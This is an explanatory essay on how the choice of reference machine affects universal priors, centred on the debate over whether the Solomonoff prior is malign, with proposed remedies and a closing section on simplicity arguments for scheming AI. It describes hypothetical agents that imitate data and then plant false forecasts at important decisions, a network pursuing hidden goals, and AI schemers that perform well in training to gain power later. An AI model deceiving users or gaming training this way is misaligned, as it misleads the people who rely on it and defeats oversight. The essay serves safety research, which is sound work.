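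Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues on neural networks that compute yes-or-no functions. When they chose a network's parameters at random, functions rated as simple by a standard compression method were more likely to appear. They used that rating as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and saw a similarity to Solomonoff's prior. For Sterkenburg, the finding identifies one bias, and the next question is which kinds of data that bias suits. Describing it as an approximation to the universal prior does not help answer that question.

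Ebtekar and colleagues cite Sterkenburg when they ask what simplicity is relative to, and they answer that it is relative to the observer's information. Both sides agree that every learner needs a bias that data alone cannot justify. Still, the regret theorem gives a reason to want a prior that includes every accessible predictor, since a forecaster who leaves one out can do worse than it by an unbounded amount. But nobody can compute M^q, and every computable substitute leaves some predictors out.

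The choice of machine can matter even more for these substitutes. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program a share of 2^(−n) of the computing time. Suppose a good predictor has a 20-bit program on one machine and a 60-bit program on another. With an ideal universal prior, a user of the second machine loses at most about 40 bits more. With the approximation, the predictor also runs about a trillion times more slowly on the second machine, so its forecasts may come too late to use.

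## Where does the machine enter the argument that universal priors are malign?

Some of the programs in a universal prior simulate whole universes, and intelligent agents may evolve in some of them. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such agents would have a reason to influence anyone who uses the prior, and that the programs containing them might outweigh those that describe the user's own world. A hypothesis is malign if agents inside it choose its predictions to influence whoever uses the prior.

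The argument compares program lengths, and the reference machine determines how many bits it takes to describe each universe and to read data out of it. The agents also have to guess which machine the user has chosen, and a good guess gives their hypothesis more weight.

### From a simple universe to a false forecast

In Christiano's example, an AI system conditions a universal prior on the bits from a camera and uses the forecasts to make economically important decisions. The correct hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's signal. The laws of physics may have a short description, but the program must also specify which planet the camera is on, how the camera moves, and how its signal turns into bits.

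A malign hypothesis goes through another universe:

1. A short program runs a large universe with simple laws for a very long time. Christiano expects that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could do this.
2. Life evolves somewhere in that universe and spreads until it controls most of it.
3. The inhabitants discover that their laws have a short description. They infer that some short programs run their universe and print what happens at a particular place, so their behavior there affects the universal prior.
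4. They search other possible universes for people who use a universal prior to make important decisions.
5. At the places that short programs are most likely to read, they write out the data that one of these people has observed. Programs that read those places predict the data correctly and keep their weight.
6. When an important decision arrives, they write a false continuation that leads the user to act as they would like.

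The agents never find out whether any of this worked.

Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions need not be longer than one that is always correct. The program contains only the universe, and it needs no instruction to switch because the switch follows from what the agents in that universe want.

Xu also explains why the shortest program might be so indirect. He imagines a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 100 letters then takes 1,000. But Python has a command, *exec*, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The programmer can type *exec* in 40 letters and then put the original 100 letters in quotation marks. For nearly every program, the shortest version in the new language uses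 *exec* to run the old code, and loses any safety features the new language was supposed to add. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs our data might do so by simulating somebody else's universe.

### Counting the bits

If the honest hypothesis needs h bits and the malign one needs m, the odds in favor of the malign one are 2^(h−m) to 1. Both have predicted all the data so far, so the data don't change these odds. The following numbers are invented:

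| | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' universe | – | 150 bits |
| An output channel that the agents control | – | 40 bits |
| The agents decide to try | – | 20 bits |
| Our universe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| This camera's data | 300 bits | 100 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 510 bits |

Some of these entries are probabilities expressed in bits. For example, 20 bits in the third row means about one civilization in a million makes the attempt. The malign hypothesis also needs 200 bits for our universe, assuming the agents search possible universes in proportion to their weight in the prior.

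The malign hypothesis saves 200 bits in the fifth row. The honest program has to pick out the camera from all the ways of reading bits from our universe, nearly all of which are useless. The agents choose from a much shorter list because they consider only data that somebody is using to make an important decision. Participants in the debate call this kind of saving the anthropic update.

With these numbers, the honest hypothesis is still ahead by about 1,000 to 1. But the agents can shorten their list further by considering which machines people use. Suppose only one important prediction in a billion uses a machine on which the agents' universe has such a short description. The agents have little influence over the other predictions, so they ignore them, which shortens the list by another 30 bits. The malign total falls to 480 bits, and the malign hypothesis is ahead by about a million to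 1.

The user's next forecast may still be correct, since the agents gain nothing by lying about unimportant bits. Suppose that at each important decision, a tenth of the malign weight predicts the same false outcome. The user then gives that outcome a probability of about 10%. If it doesn't happen, the programs that predicted it are ruled out and the other malign programs remain. After about 130 such decisions, the honest and malign hypotheses have equal weight.

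The regret bound also limits the damage. Because the honest hypothesis has a weight of at least 2^(−500), the user's total loss is at most 500 bits, and the correct bit gets a probability below 1/2 fewer than 500 times. In a discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), by the AI researcher Cole Wyeth, one participant cites such bounds as a reason for confidence. Another replies that a predictor with goals can wait as long as it likes before making the false prediction that matters. The bound allows this, because it limits the number of serious errors but not the harm each one can do.

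### The length of each universe

Xu estimates the length of a malign program from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule and can support very complex patterns. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented the game in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest version, which a friend estimates contains about 4 bytes of real information. Xu then adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output, and rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

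The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life. The shortest version also may not apply to a given user. Agents can concentrate on users whose machines describe the agents' universe briefly, but for each user only the length on that user's machine counts. The difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, far more than the 20-bit lead in the invented example. Even two machines that can emulate each other with 20-bit programs can disagree about the odds by a factor of 2⁴⁰, so one user could favor the malign hypothesis by a million to 1 while the other favors the honest one by the same odds.

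Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than a universal one. The honest program has to simulate our universe, even if that takes a long program on the chosen machine, whereas a malign program can simulate any universe that has a short description on that machine and produces suitable agents. An arbitrary change of machine may therefore replace one group of agents with another. But a designer who knew the honest program could make it the favored predictor of a seven-bit machine, which would give it at least 127/128 of the starting weight, a lead of about seven bits over everything else combined.

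In one version of the argument, the number of bits needed to describe the laws of physics cancels out. Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, supposes that the agents' universe has the same laws as the user's and differs only in its starting conditions. Each hypothesis then includes the laws, a set of starting conditions, and a pointer to the right place. A machine that needs a long description of the laws lowers the weight of both hypotheses equally, though the choice of machine still affects the other two parts. Dai adds that one advanced civilization could run a trillion simulations of the user's world. Together they would have about 40 bits more weight than one simulation, which could make up for the civilizations that never run any.

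### The output channel

A program that simulates a universe needs a rule for turning events in that universe into bits before it can print anything useful. In the Game of Life, the rule might be to print the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. The agents have to guess which rules are short on the user's machine and then control the places those rules read.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued that agents inside a simulated universe would have almost no control over the prediction. Cohen considers Turing machines that simulate a universe on their work tapes and print to a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the agents never get any evidence of what the machine prints. With 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", there are 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, and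 specifying one takes about 127 bits. For every rule that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally probable rule prints a 0.

Christiano replied that the agents write the user's entire data so far, followed by the bit they want the user to expect, rather than a single bit. They might use light of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A rule that swaps the two frequencies prints the opposite of the data, so its program is ruled out long before the important decision, leaving only programs that read the message as intended.

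This seems to answer the point about symmetry. The agents' ignorance reduces the share of output rules that work, so specifying one takes more bits, but it doesn't reverse the message in the programs that remain. The agents can also use many channels at once. Christiano argues that the honest program has a harder task, because it must read a camera that nobody designed for the purpose. If our physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data might be magnetic patterns on a moving hard drive, and a rule for reading them would need a lot of extra machinery.

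Timing is another difficulty. A monotone machine cannot erase its output, so a rule that starts printing before the agents evolve will almost certainly contradict the data. The rule has to start late or wait for a signal that would not occur naturally. Xu points out that some very large numbers have short descriptions, and that the honest program also has to start late, since cameras appear billions of years after our universe begins. If some channels change too quickly for anyone to control, the agents would have to use a slower channel with a longer description.

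The number of bits all this takes depends on the machine. One machine might have a short command for "print the cell at the center of the grid", while another might need hundreds of bits for the same rule.

### Guessing the machine

The agents can't observe the user's machine, but they can reason about it. They have more influence over users whose machines give the agents' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, which makes the saving 20 to 30 bits. In a story Christiano wrote to illustrate the argument, a civilization simulates the intellectual history of many others and finds that about one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines.

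The rarer suitable machines are, the larger the saving. If half of all users had machines that favored the agents' universe, ignoring the other half would save only one bit. Agents who guess wrong about the user's machine need more bits. Those who devote only a thousandth of their effort to the user's kind of machine need about ten more bits than those who devote all of it.

The agents may gain from the choice of machine in a second way. Suppose the user's machine needs 300 bits to describe our universe, but the agents search possible universes by a different standard, under which ours takes only 200. The malign hypothesis then needs 100 fewer bits than the honest program to describe our universe. Christiano mentions this possibility but does not say how large the effect would be. The difference in standards could also work against the agents if theirs made our universe harder to find.

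### Programming the saving directly

The anthropic update seems to require agents who know which predictions matter. Cohen objected that a program could make the same update without agents, so nobody inside it would have a reason to lie. The program would search for data that people use to make important decisions with this prior, and predict accordingly.

In the invented example, the direct program needs 200 bits for our universe, 100 for the camera's data, and some number more to define an important prediction. The malign hypothesis needs 210 bits for the agents, their channel and their decision to try. The direct program therefore wins if the definition takes fewer than 210 bits, and this is still true after both save 30 bits by taking the machine into account.

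Cohen offered rough estimates of the real numbers:

| | Cohen's guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Direct program, for comparison | 30 bits | 18–100 |

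The first five guesses add up to 96 bits, so the direct program is ahead by 66 bits. After some discussion, Cohen lowered the third guess to 25 bits, which still leaves a lead of 51.

Christiano disagreed for two reasons. First, a program that can search universes for important predictions could instead search for something easier to define, such as the most energetic events, and agents could arrange those events to carry their message. Christiano thought it extremely likely that some such target would have a shorter definition than "important prediction". Second, a program that searches for important predictions directly has to describe the user's prior, and so the reference machine, in the machine's own language. Christiano expected this to take more bits than describing the simplest universes with life, whose inhabitants can work out the rest.

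Cohen replied that the agents face a similar overhead, because a universe where advanced agents can evolve must also support general computation. The length of a machine's description in its own language also varies between machines. A designer could include a short command that runs the machine as a subroutine, which would remove part of the direct program's disadvantage. Neither side has written out the programs, and the ranges in Cohen's table are wide enough to allow either result.

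They also disagreed about motivation. The fourth and fifth guesses imply that about one civilization in a million tries to deceive a user, a figure that Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. Xu lists several reasons for agents not to try. The search would take computing power that they could use for other things, and groups with opposing goals might cancel each other out. Xu replies that one simple universe may dominate on any given machine, and that rival groups could take turns at random. If a hundred groups each act with a probability of 1%, each gives up only about seven bits.

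### Can the agents predict an uncomputable forecaster?

The agents live inside a program, so they can only carry out computable reasoning. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this undermines their search for users. The agents can influence the ideal universal prior, but no program can compute it, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but that approximation would favor programs that run quickly and give little weight to one that simulates billions of years of evolution before it prints anything.

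Simulating a user also creates a loop. If the user's approximation runs the agents' program, then a full simulation of the user contains a slower copy of the agents. By the time the simulated user reads the agents' output, that moment is long past for the agents. nostalgebraist accepts that they might get around this by inferring the result without running the whole simulation.

One reply under the post develops that possibility with an analogy. An expert competing with nine others for a government's trust can guess what will impress the government without building a copy of it, and the agents could likewise reason in general terms about who uses universal priors and why. nostalgebraist answers that small errors can matter when an approximation contains further approximations of itself, and compares this to the way a thin layer of air around a wing changes how the wing behaves.

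Participants also discussed reflective oracles, which are idealized devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device. Their answers are partly random, which avoids contradictions. One participant suspected that the agents could then send only random noise, because an agent that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts forces the oracle to answer at random. Another replied that if only two out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent with the oracle's answers, the oracle still provides 99 bits of information. No participant had a formal model that would settle the question.

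General reasoning may be enough to find a user, but imitating the user's data requires much more precision. If the agents' predictions lose 0.01 bits per observation relative to the honest program, a 20-bit lead is gone after 2,000 observations, and a camera produces far more than that. The agents therefore need a nearly exact simulation of our history. Christiano acknowledges that such simulations may require a lot of computation, and that the universal prior conditioned on real data could turn out to be benign for this reason.

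The honest hypothesis has a related problem, because no program, including the honest one, could simulate our universe exactly if somebody in it used an uncomputable prior. Another reply to nostalgebraist calls the objection basically correct, but says that it shows the hypothetical is confused, and that the answer depends on how the user accesses the prior.

### A prior that does not expect to be inside the world

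Wyeth had been skeptical of the argument for a different reason. If a universal prior gives serious weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators may interfere, perhaps we should too, and the forecast is a reasonable conclusion rather than an attack. Wyeth partly changed this view in 2025, after talking with other researchers at a conference.

A universal prior does not assume that its user is part of the world. People know that a brain or a computer makes their predictions, so they expect their observations to come from sensors attached to one. Under a universal prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs bits to specify a sensor that belongs to a predictor. The agents are interested only in decision-makers, so they need no extra bits for most of this information.

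Much of the saving in the invented example comes from this. If the prior already included the assumption that the data came from somebody making an important prediction, the honest hypothesis would need only 100 bits for the camera's data and 300 in total. It would then lead the malign hypothesis by 180 bits, even after the agents had guessed the machine. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy similarly blames the use of hypotheses that refer directly to the user's own observations. Such hypotheses need extra rules to connect the physical world to those observations, and malign hypotheses gain their advantage by needing fewer bits for these rules.

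Wyeth is unsure whether specifying such a sensor takes more bits than specifying the agents' universe, but thinks the difference cannot be large. The argument also depends on many other conditions. The agents' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they may have to coordinate with rivals they cannot fully model. The user's universe has to be computable, and the user must be able to reason about the agents.

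A complete malign hypothesis also has to specify when the agents intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Wyeth infers that such moments become rare over time, so the user eventually learns not to expect interference. But this may take many years, and the risk is greatest around important decisions.

### Does it matter in practice?

Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice" and isn't sure the question has any bearing on real AI systems. Charlie Steiner takes a similar position in the title of his 2022 LessWrong post, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu also allows that the problem may not be relevant in the real world, because the prior is so hard to compute.

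A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post gives a more specific reason. The argument applies to a system with a built-in module that infers where the system is among all possible universes and acts on the answer without questioning it. A system that grew out of a language model would be unlikely to reason so naively, and could dismiss malign hypotheses much as people do.

Kosoy disagrees and considers the details of universal priors largely irrelevant. In Kosoy's view, the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful system that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which universes are likely to contain simulators. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi likewise argues that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. If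 they are right, a system without a reference machine could face the same problem.

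## Can malign hypotheses be removed by choosing a machine or by conditioning?

Because malign hypotheses are computable, a remedy that keeps the prior universal can only make them less probable relative to honest hypotheses. In the invented example, once the agents have guessed the user's machine, the malign hypothesis takes 480 bits and the honest one 500. This 20-bit difference favors the malign hypothesis by about a million to one, and a remedy has to shift the odds by more than that for the honest hypothesis to become more probable.

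### A different machine

If a malign hypothesis has an m-bit codeword on U, and V can emulate U with c bits, then the hypothesis needs at most m + c bits on V. For example, suppose the malign hypothesis takes 480 bits on U, the honest one takes 500, and c is 30. On V, the malign hypothesis then needs at most 510 bits and the honest one at most 530. Switching to V helps only if it shortens the honest hypothesis relative to the malign one by more than 20 bits.

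If V can emulate U with c bits and U can emulate V with d bits, switching between them can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most 2^(c+d). For a hypothesis that is 20 bits behind another to end up 10 bits ahead, c + d must be at least 30. Switching between two machines that can emulate each other with ten-bit codewords can't do this, because c + d is only 20.

A version of the seven-bit machine that reads only one bit can give the honest hypothesis half the tapes. The malign one then needs 481 bits, so the honest one is 480 bits ahead. This shifts the odds by 500 bits, so U's codeword for this machine must be at least 499 bits long. The codeword is that long because it has to contain the honest program. A designer who could write that program would already know the relevant physics, where the camera is, and how its signal turns into bits, so they could make forecasts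 without a universal prior.

A designer might know only part of this, such as the laws of physics. Suppose a short command for those laws cuts the description of our universe from 200 bits to 50. The honest program's total length then falls to 350 bits. But the malign hypothesis also includes 200 bits for our universe, because the agents have to find it among all the universes they could search. If they search using the new machine's weights, the malign total falls to 330 bits, which is still 20 bits shorter than the honest program. The command therefore helps only against agents who did not expect it. Reducing the 300 bits that the honest program needs for the camera's data would help more, since the agents find the camera in a different way.

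The user could also try to make the machine hard to guess. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses using very precise historical data to choose the machine, so that agents would have to simulate that history to predict the choice. In our example, this would cancel the 30 bits the agents saved by guessing the machine, and the honest hypothesis would lead by 10 bits. Xu notes that the idea relies on the assumptions that precise histories are hard to simulate and that agents in different universes cannot coordinate. The first assumption is doubtful here, because the agents already need a nearly exact simulation of our history to imitate the camera.

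### More data

Both hypotheses predict ordinary observations, so these observations leave the odds at a million to one. A malign hypothesis loses weight only when it makes a false prediction and the user sees what really happens.

Before any data arrive, the regret bound allows the user to lose 500 bits. By the time the agents are ready to lie, the user has already lost about 480 of these on data that both hypotheses predicted correctly. The honest hypothesis now has a share of about one in a million, so the remaining loss is at most about 20 bits. If the honest hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, the number of future errors is limited as follows:

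| Probability the user gave to what happened | Minimum loss per error | Maximum number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 bit | 20 |
| Below 1/10 | 3.3 bits | 6 |
| Below 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 3 |
| Below 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 |

The bound also limits how often the user can give interference a probability of at least 1% when none occurs. Each time adds at least 0.0145 bits to the user's loss, so this can happen at most about 1,380 times.

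Wei Dai, in a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, argues that waiting for more data does not remove malign hypotheses. Once the moment for interference has passed in one simulation, the agents can stop it and reuse the computer for a new simulation that starts from the undisturbed history, so they would always have simulations that match the data so far. However, the programs that point to these later simulations were given their weight before any data arrived, and their total weight is fixed. The agents can spread that weight over many moments, but the probability assigned to interference cannot stay at the same level forever.

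A user who can check outcomes before acting could get a stronger guarantee. Suppose the user waits to see the outcome whenever hypotheses that together hold at least one two-millionth of the remaining weight disagree with the rest. The honest hypothesis is always above this threshold, so the user never acts on a forecast that it contradicts. Each check eliminates at least one two-millionth of the remaining weight, which limits the number of checks to about 28 million.

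That requires a lot of waiting, and some outcomes cannot be checked before the decision. Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar objection to a suggestion under Xu's post that an AI system should stop and ask for help when its motivations conflict. If every tiny conflict causes a pause, the system will always be paused. But Kosoy expects the malign hypotheses to be astronomically more probable than the true one, so a system that ignores small conflicts would follow them.

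Xu gives another reason to doubt that data will help. By the time of an important decision, the data show that somebody is using a universal prior, on a particular machine, for something that matters. Xu guesses that this information amounts to at least a million bytes, while describing a universe with agents takes only 10 to 1,000. That leaves plenty of bytes for describing agents who care about this decision. Xu admits that the reasoning may be backwards. It also doesn't determine which hypothesis gets more weight, because any part of the million bytes that both hypotheses must specify cancels out.

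### Conditioning on the absence of malign agents

A user can't condition on "no malign agents are choosing my data" or "I am not in a simulation", because Bayes' rule requires an event, which here means a set of possible data sequences, and neither statement describes one. A simulation that never interferes produces the same data as the world it copies. The two have different programs but are the same hypothesis, so moving weight from one program to the other doesn't change any forecast.

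The user could instead condition on an event such as "the camera's data will always obey the laws of physics". A universal machine could approximate the conditioned prior, as it could for the statement about bit 1000, if a program can detect violations. But that program would have to calculate what the laws imply for this particular camera, so it would need most of the honest program.

Another option is to exclude programs according to how they work. By Rice's theorem, no general test can identify the programs that produce malign hypotheses, so the designer would need a list of acceptable programs, and it is hard to say what belongs on it. A ban on programs that contain agents would exclude the correct program, because it simulates our universe, which contains people. One of those people might even stand in front of the camera to influence the user.

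Banning the agents also doesn't ban their predictions. Suppose they would imitate the camera until a certain decision and then predict a false outcome. A program without agents can make the same predictions by running the honest program, counting to that decision and printing the false outcome. If these extra instructions add 60 bits to the honest program's 500, the new program has 560 bits, compared with 480 for the malign hypothesis. A successful ban would therefore leave the false prediction possible but much less probable, since the program making it would be 80 bits longer than the malign hypothesis and 60 bits longer than the honest one.

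To enforce the ban, a designer could allow only programs too limited to contain agents, such as small statistical models, and leave everything else in M with a weight of 2^(−100). The malign hypothesis then takes 580 bits to specify. Suppose the best allowed model loses 0.01 bits more per observation than the malign hypothesis. The malign hypothesis catches up after at most 58,000 observations, which a camera can supply quickly. The honest hypothesis is not among the allowed programs either, and it catches up 2,000 observations later.

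Some participants in the discussion of Wyeth's post look for a remedy in how the agent makes decisions. If an agent has a firm policy of never doing what simulators want, they have no reason to simulate it. Another participant replies that the agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply this policy, and that model comes from the prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about the world.

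### Conditioning on being part of the world

Wyeth traced much of the agents' advantage to the fact that a universal prior does not assume its user is part of the world. A designer could try to add this assumption by giving half the prior's weight to a program, D, like the direct program Cohen proposed. D searches possible universes for someone using this machine to make an important prediction, and prints that person's data.

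The honest hypothesis can now use D to find the camera. But the agents' simulation of the user also contains somebody making an important prediction, so D can find that copy too and read its data directly, which means the agents no longer need an output channel. Both hypotheses still have to specify our universe and this camera's data. The malign one also needs 150 bits for the agents' universe and 20 for their decision to try, so the honest hypothesis is now 170 bits shorter, whereas before it was 20 bits longer.

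This is a large improvement, but it relies on the agents' universe taking many extra bits to describe. Their universe could share our laws, as Dai supposed, or even be our own universe at a later date, in which case it needs no extra description. The only extra bits are then the 20 for the agents' decision to try. If D picks at random among the original user and Dai's trillion copies, the copies gain about 40 bits and the malign hypothesis is 20 bits ahead again. Anyone who believed that most people in their position were simulated would now face the same problem, even without a universal prior.

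D needs some test for recognizing a user, and agents may also be able to manipulate the search by building decoys that pass this test and carry whatever data the agents choose. The designer would have to make the test strict enough to exclude decoys without excluding the real user.

In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy writes that any robust defense against malign hypotheses probably requires giving up hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations. One person replying to Kosoy doubts that programmers will have such fine control over a real system's hypotheses. People somehow connect their picture of the world to their experience, but this seems to emerge from learning rather than from a particular built-in rule.

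### Penalizing running time

Malign programs can be short but very slow, so a prior that penalizes slow programs might give the honest hypothesis more weight than the malign ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, called the speed prior, in 2002. It is based on a search in phases. In phase i, each program of ℓ ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves the number of steps a program is allotted.

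Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the probability Schmidhuber's prior gives to x is, up to a constant factor,

Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs for x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. They also propose a variant that is closer to M:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

In the variant, doubling a program's running time costs as much as adding one bit to its length. Both priors are computable, but neither is computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. Filan and colleagues prove the following results:

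| | Schmidhuber's prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute it in general | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to compute it on sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Predicts such sequences well | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts random sources well if their probabilities are computable in polynomial time | Left open | Yes |

For example, suppose a 500-bit program prints the first n bits of the data in n³ steps. Under the variant, the user's total loss is at most 500 + 3 log₂ n bits, or about 560 bits after a million observations. The bound for M would stay at 500 bits, but M is not computable. Because speed priors are computable, Putnam's recipe also produces computable sequences that these priors never learn to predict.

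Suppose that the honest program takes 2^300 steps to reach the present and the malign one takes 2^350. Under the variant, the totals are 800 bits for the honest program and 830 for the malign one, which favors the honest program by 30 bits. Under Schmidhuber's prior, which counts length twice, the totals are 1,300 and 1,310, so the advantage is only 10 bits. Xu points out that the result could be different if some universe contains very fast agents.

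A time penalty lowers the weight of the honest program as well as the malign one. A statistical model of the camera's data with a 700-bit program that takes 2^40 steps would have a penalized length of 740 bits and rank ahead of both. One participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* objects that time limits usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. Another prefers such limits and doesn't see this as a problem, arguing that most of science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less computation. That participant's version considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, and has a regret bound relative to each of them.

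The first participant answers that a search through fast programs may find a good predictor that has its own goals, which the regret bound doesn't rule out. Xu summarizes a related argument by Evan Hubinger. One fast way to classify data is to search for a neural network that does it and then use that network. Requiring the network to be fast may make the search take longer. The program with the shortest total running time may therefore use a network that wastes some time, and that network could use the wasted time to pursue goals.

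Speed priors also depend more heavily on the reference machine. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can emulate another with only a polynomial slowdown, which could square the running time. A program that takes 2^300 steps on one machine could then take 2^600 on another, adding 300 bits to its penalty on top of the bits needed for the emulator. This added penalty grows with the running time, so the usual proof no longer gives a fixed limit on how much two machines' priors can differ.

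### Penalizing memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, penalize memory instead of time. Their idealized agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator. Its work is divided into episodes, and it tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect that reward. But the agent might wrongly come to believe, for example, that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, and try to get someone to change that number after the door opens.

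Such a belief can fit all past data, so Cohen and colleagues rely on the prior to make it improbable. Each hypothesis is a machine with two work tapes. One has a fixed length of ℓ cells. The other is unlimited, but the machine can't move along it during an episode. A machine with S internal states gets a weight proportional to

β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² N_S),

where N_S is the number of machines with S states and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/1,024, each extra cell of memory on the fixed tape costs ten bits. A model that keeps track of the outside world during an episode should need more of these cells than one that waits until the episode is over.

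Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, roughly, its reward does not depend on outside events that the agent causes during the episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory during episodes than the true model. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1. The proof considers the combined weight of all models that need more memory than the true model. With a small enough β, this combined weight starts far below the true model's weight, and the probability that it keeps rising above the true model's weight is small.

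The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. Before it happens, the agent may spend any finite number of episodes using models that are not benign, and one such episode could be enough to cause harm.

It is also unclear whether the memory assumption holds for Christiano's agents. They could do most of their work between episodes, when memory use is not penalized, and prepare a compact set of predictions for the next one. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the assumption from a comparison of neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks. The tasks with two or three state variables needed networks 20 and 8 units wide, while two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to model, but the comparison did not include models that contain scheming agents.

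BoMAI gives up some universality because each model has a fixed amount of memory during an episode, however long the history becomes. In return, if the truth is among its models, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who guides its exploration. The design is impractical because the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. According to notes added to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the agent, an early version of the prior penalized the length of a machine's description. An objection from Christiano led to a penalty on the number of states instead, and the version published in 2020 uses a completely different prior.

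### Learning the prior from people

Christiano is also concerned about systems with no explicit universal prior. *Better priors as a safety problem* argues that training a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network need more data and generalize in ways that people would not endorse. Christiano proposes using human judgment instead, an approach known as "learning the prior".

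The proposal starts with a written body of background knowledge and hypotheses. People judge how plausible the text is before seeing the data, and what someone who believed it would predict. The next step is to search for the text that best combines plausibility with fit to the data. People then use that text to make predictions about new cases, and a neural network learns to imitate them. Because the network trains on people's answers to the same kinds of cases it will face, it should not have to extrapolate from the original data by itself.

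A text about agents in another universe would get only as much initial weight as people think it deserves. If they consider it a billion times less plausible than an ordinary account of the camera, it starts about 30 bits behind. Weighting texts by human judgment addresses the malign argument more directly than a penalty on time or memory, because people can judge a hypothesis by its description of the world. It also doesn't require a definition of "malign" that a program could apply.

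This limits the system to learning what people can write down and judge. The regret bound no longer covers patterns that no acceptable text describes. A text that captured everything relevant to a hard problem might also be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI systems to help them judge it, and those systems would already have to be trustworthy. A designer could cover the missing patterns by mixing in a universal prior with a small weight, but this would bring back the malign hypotheses. As with the statistical models, those hypotheses would gain posterior weight wherever the human predictions were less accurate than theirs.

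The proposal is still a sketch. The overview *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as an instructive idea rather than a complete plan, and also discusses problems raised by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving.

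## Do simplicity arguments about advanced AI depend on the description language?

Some arguments about advanced AI rely on description length without using a universal prior. Their premise is that training favors simple solutions, and their conclusion is about what a trained system will probably want. If two solutions differ by only a few bits, changing the description language can reverse the conclusion, but no ordinary change of language will reverse a difference of thousands of bits.

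### Schemers with simple goals

A schemer is an AI system that performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the arguments that ordinary training would produce a schemer. The systems it considers are neural networks, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers in many small steps, each of which should improve performance.

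Suppose we reward a system for collecting gold coins during short training episodes. A system whose goal is to get gold coins in the current episode will do well. So will one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over all time, if it understands its situation and expects good performance to protect its goal from further training. Staples or a very wide range of other long-term goals would work equally well, so training can produce a schemer with the simplest of these goals, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a goal close to what is rewarded. If training tends to find simple solutions, this favors schemers.

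Carlsmith discusses a version of the simplicity argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who in 2022 added up the complexity of a system's world model, its procedure for pursuing goals, and the goal itself. All the candidate systems share the first two, so only the length of the goal matters. Hubinger measures length by imagining the network's algorithm rewritten in a programming language such as Python. Carlsmith notes that the result depends on the language. The usual reply is that changing the language adds only a constant, but Carlsmith finds it unclear when such a constant is small enough to ignore.

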